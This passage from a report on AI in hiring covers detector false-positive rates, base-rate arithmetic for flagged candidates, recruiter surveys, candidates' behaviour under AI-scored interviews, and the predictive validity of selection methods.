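|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Editing changed the results even though the writers and content stayed the same, so some detectors respond to style as well as to who wrote the text. A candidate who asks a friend to correct her English could become more or less likely to be flagged, depending on the detector. Park and colleagues used each detector as released, and better settings would probably have improved the worst results. A rate of 0% doesn't by itself show that a detector is good, because one that never flagged anyone would also score 0%.

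There is less evidence about disabled writers. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran a detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from communities for autistic people as AI-generated, compared with 1.5% of posts from general ones. When they cut longer posts to exactly 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The gap is small, and the study provides little evidence about current tools because the detector dates from 2019.

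Short texts are a particular problem for employers, who receive many of them. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) found that a single cut-off score produced very different rates of false accusation for different kinds of text, such as encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews. It recommends against making decisions about individuals based on a short-text detector alone. Detectors also do badly when a person has edited AI-written sentences or mixed them with their own, as many candidates probably do.

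Chambers and Kelley also point out that a plagiarism checker shows the copied passage, which the accused can dispute, while an AI detector gives only a verdict and a probability. Honest candidates can therefore defend themselves only by showing drafts or explaining the work in person.

### When honest candidates get flagged

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the bank and 200 of them use AI covertly. A check catches 70% of those 200, which is 140 people, and wrongly flags 10% of the 800 honest candidates, which is 80 people. Of the 220 flagged candidates, 80 (36%) are honest. The check misses the other 60 people who used AI covertly.

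The probability that a flagged candidate cheated is 64% here, and it depends heavily on how common cheating is. A recruiter may wrongly assume it is 90% after hearing that the check wrongly flags only 10% of honest people.

| Candidates using AI covertly | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Honest share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 1,000 | 35 | 95 | 73% |
| 200 of 1,000 | 140 | 80 | 36% |
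| 500 of 1,000 | 350 | 50 | 13% |

A check that wrongly flagged only 1% of honest candidates would do far better. With 200 cheats, it would flag 148 people, 8 of them honest. GPTZero's results on the old admissions essays suggest that a 1% rate is achievable for essays of a few hundred words. There are no comparable results for checks based on pauses and eye movements.

Error rates can also differ between groups in ways that an average doesn't show. Suppose 200 of the 800 honest candidates speak English as a second language, and the check wrongly flags 25% of them but only 5% of the others. It flags 50 second-language speakers and 30 others, so the overall rate is still 10%. But second-language speakers account for nearly two-thirds of the false positives, though they are only a quarter of the honest candidates. A bank that asked the vendor only for an overall error rate would miss this disparity.

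The same arithmetic applies to monitoring software, which looks for signs such as a candidate's eyes leaving the camera. The interview company Fabric found signs of cheating in 38.5% of interviews, but we need the software's error rates to estimate how many candidates cheated. If it catches 70% of cheats and wrongly flags 10% of honest candidates, about 48% cheated. If it still catches 70% but wrongly flags 30%, about 21% did. Independent tests of these error rates are hard to find.

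Requiring two checks to agree before flagging a candidate would help if their mistakes were unrelated. With the error rates in the bank's example, two such checks would both flag 98 of the 200 cheats and only 8 honest candidates. But an interviewer and a program that both react to long pauses will tend to flag the same nervous people. The bank would do better to respond to a flag by asking the candidate to explain her memo in person, where an honest candidate can clear herself.

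Many recruiters think they have turned away real candidates they mistook for AI. In Greenhouse's 2026 survey, 90% admitted doing so, according to *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'* (Cawley, 2026). *Is That Applicant Real?* (Employment Practices Solutions, 2026) reports that the survey covered 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in the United States, Britain, Ireland, Germany and Australia. *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* (Kitson, 2026) gives a figure of 89% for the 500 respondents in Britain and Ireland.

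The 90% is a share of recruiters, not of rejections, so a recruiter who turned away one real person counts the same as one who does it every day. Most rejected applicants also never get a chance to prove a recruiter wrong, and a "real" candidate may still have used AI against the rules. The survey shows that recruiters doubt their own screening, which fits the evidence on how hard screening is. But Greenhouse sells an alternative to employers' current methods, so it gains when employers distrust them.

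### Interviews run or scored by AI

Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, proposes offering every applicant a voice interview with an AI, because only five in 100 applications now lead to an interview. In the British and Irish part of the survey, 41% of employers used AI interviews. Of those, 63% said they could evaluate more candidates than they could by hand, and 36% said they had found strong candidates they would otherwise have missed. Employers would need to know how those candidates performed on the job to be sure they were strong.

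Candidates' views on AI interviews seem to depend on the question. Kitson reports that only 8% of job seekers in Britain and Ireland would refuse one. But *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview*, from Recruiting Headlines, reports that in another Greenhouse survey, of 2,950 active job seekers, 38% had walked away from a hiring process because it included an AI interview. If the people who walk away have plenty of other offers, an employer could lose some of its best applicants.

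AI scoring can also change how candidates behave. *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?* (Melancon, 2026) describes a University of Georgia study of hundreds of online job seekers who recorded answers to set questions. Candidates who knew that an AI would evaluate them reported exaggerating considerably more than those who expected a human, and an analysis of their videos supported this. They told the researchers that they had to embellish when they didn't know what the evaluator wanted.

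The AI scored people who exaggerated their qualifications as highly as people who described the same qualifications honestly. Human evaluators generally gave the exaggerators lower scores. An employer that switches from human to AI scoring may therefore both encourage exaggeration and stop penalising it.

The researchers also found that explaining the AI's criteria to candidates solved this problem. They told one group that the AI would look at facial expressions, the sentiment of what they said and specific keywords, and would rate qualities such as teamwork and job-related ability. These candidates were as authentic as those who expected a human. Employers often keep their criteria secret for fear that candidates will game them, but in this experiment secrecy made candidates less authentic. Most employers could be more open, since 70% of the job seekers in the Greenhouse survey said nobody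 had clearly told them in advance about the AI's role.

A different kind of AI might detect when candidates exaggerate. *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (2026) reports that models analysing the facial expressions and head movements of real job candidates did this better than human interviewers. The researchers compared the models' estimates with how much candidates said they had exaggerated, since only the candidates know, but candidates may not admit it. Before using such a system, an employer would need to know how it rates autistic candidates, people with facial paralysis and others whose expressions differ from the average.

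Neither study tested whether an AI interviewer detects a candidate reading another AI's answers. Candidates can easily do that in a remote interview with no human present.

### Whether the tests pick better workers

A bank could remove every cheat and still choose the wrong analysts if its tests predict job performance poorly. Psychologists have measured this predictive validity for decades, and the usual figures come from two large reviews, *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, 1998) and *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Paul Sackett and colleagues, 2022). The second review revised the estimates in the first.

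| Hiring method | Correlation with job performance, 1998 | Revised estimate, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers by the same rules. A work sample is a task taken from the job, such as the bank's memo. With a correlation of 0.42, people who score one standard deviation above average in the interview will perform, on average, 0.42 standard deviations above average at work, or at about the 66th percentile. That is useful to a bank hiring many people but is a weak guide to how any one of them will perform.

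The estimates fell because Sackett and colleagues found that earlier work had often adjusted the correlations between test scores and job performance upwards too much. Researchers make this adjustment because employers see the job performance only of people they hired, who differ less from one another than all the applicants did, and this makes a test look weaker than it is. Romaniuk sensibly concludes that structured interviews still rank highly, but that older figures and simple rankings aren't settled.

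Nearly all of this research predates capable AI assistants, which could raise or lower the figures. If AI help with a take-home work sample added variation in scores that was unrelated to job ability and as large as the existing variation, a correlation of 0.33 would fall to about 0.23. But if good analysts get more out of AI than weak ones, the correlation could rise, as the model by Cowgill and colleagues predicts for job applications.

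The jobs have also changed since the old studies, which measured whether tests predicted performance in work done without AI. An unaided test may now predict performance less well if an AI assistant does most of the work, or better if the person's main contribution is catching the assistant's mistakes. The estimate for structured interviews probably carries over best to in-person interviews, but even then the job performance being predicted may be different.

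Research on how to run interviews is less likely to go out of date. Romaniuk cites evidence that hiring decisions become more consistent when interviewers split a judgement into parts, agree on standards beforehand and combine independent ratings. This would also limit the damage from one interviewer's hunch that a candidate is reading from a screen.

Evidence on the newer tests is scarce. Anthropic reported that early scores on its puzzle test matched the quality of candidates' past work, but did not report how scores correlated with performance after hiring. A 2026 industry report, described in a press release on ace.media, found that some assessment formats are far harder to manipulate than others, but a format that is hard to manipulate may still test skills the job doesn't need.

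Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, tested ways for an AI to score interview answers, using 540 answers written by another AI. Some methods could postpone a decision when an answer gave too little evidence, which is useful because leaving something out doesn't show that a candidate can't do it. In the final test of 216 answers, a method that only scored each answer reached a decision on 71% of them and disagreed with the reference judgement in about 2% of those decisions. A method that also required supporting quotations and consistent results across rewordings reached a decision on 85% and disagreed in about 4% of those decisions. AI also helped produce the reference judgements, and Alsayed states that the results don't establish that the methods are valid in real recruitment.

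No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how strongly scores on AI-allowed or AI-resistant tests correlate with later job performance. Employers who use these tests are relying on the reasoning behind them and on their own impressions of the people they hired.

### A study that would settle it

Researchers could measure detection accuracy by staging realistic interviews and randomly assigning some volunteers to use AI covertly. Interviewers and monitoring software would judge whether each volunteer had used AI, without knowing the assignments. The study would need enough second-language speakers and disabled people to calculate a separate error rate for each group. With 400 volunteers in a group who did not use AI, researchers could estimate a false-positive rate of 10% to within about three percentage points.

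Finding out whether the tests pick better workers would take longer. Every applicant could take an unaided test, a test with AI allowed, and a take-home test followed by a discussion, in random order. The employer would seal the scores and hire by its usual method, so that some people with low scores would also get jobs. A year later, managers who had never seen the scores would rate each person's work. Researchers would also separate each worker's ability from the AI's by planting errors in AI drafts to see who caught them and by testing everyone without AI.

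If separate groups took two different tests, such a study would need about 325 hires in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a correlation of 0.4 from one of 0.2. Giving everyone all the tests would usually reduce that number, but a bank that hires six analysts a year would still need decades. Several banks could pool their results if they used the same tests and rated performance the same way.

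Candidates would have better AI models by the time the performance ratings came in, and those models might make any particular puzzle useless. Researchers should therefore use several tasks for each format and record which models candidates could use. If watching people work with AI predicted performance better than an unaided interview did, across many tasks and two or three generations of models, employers could rely on that result even after replacing every task in the study.
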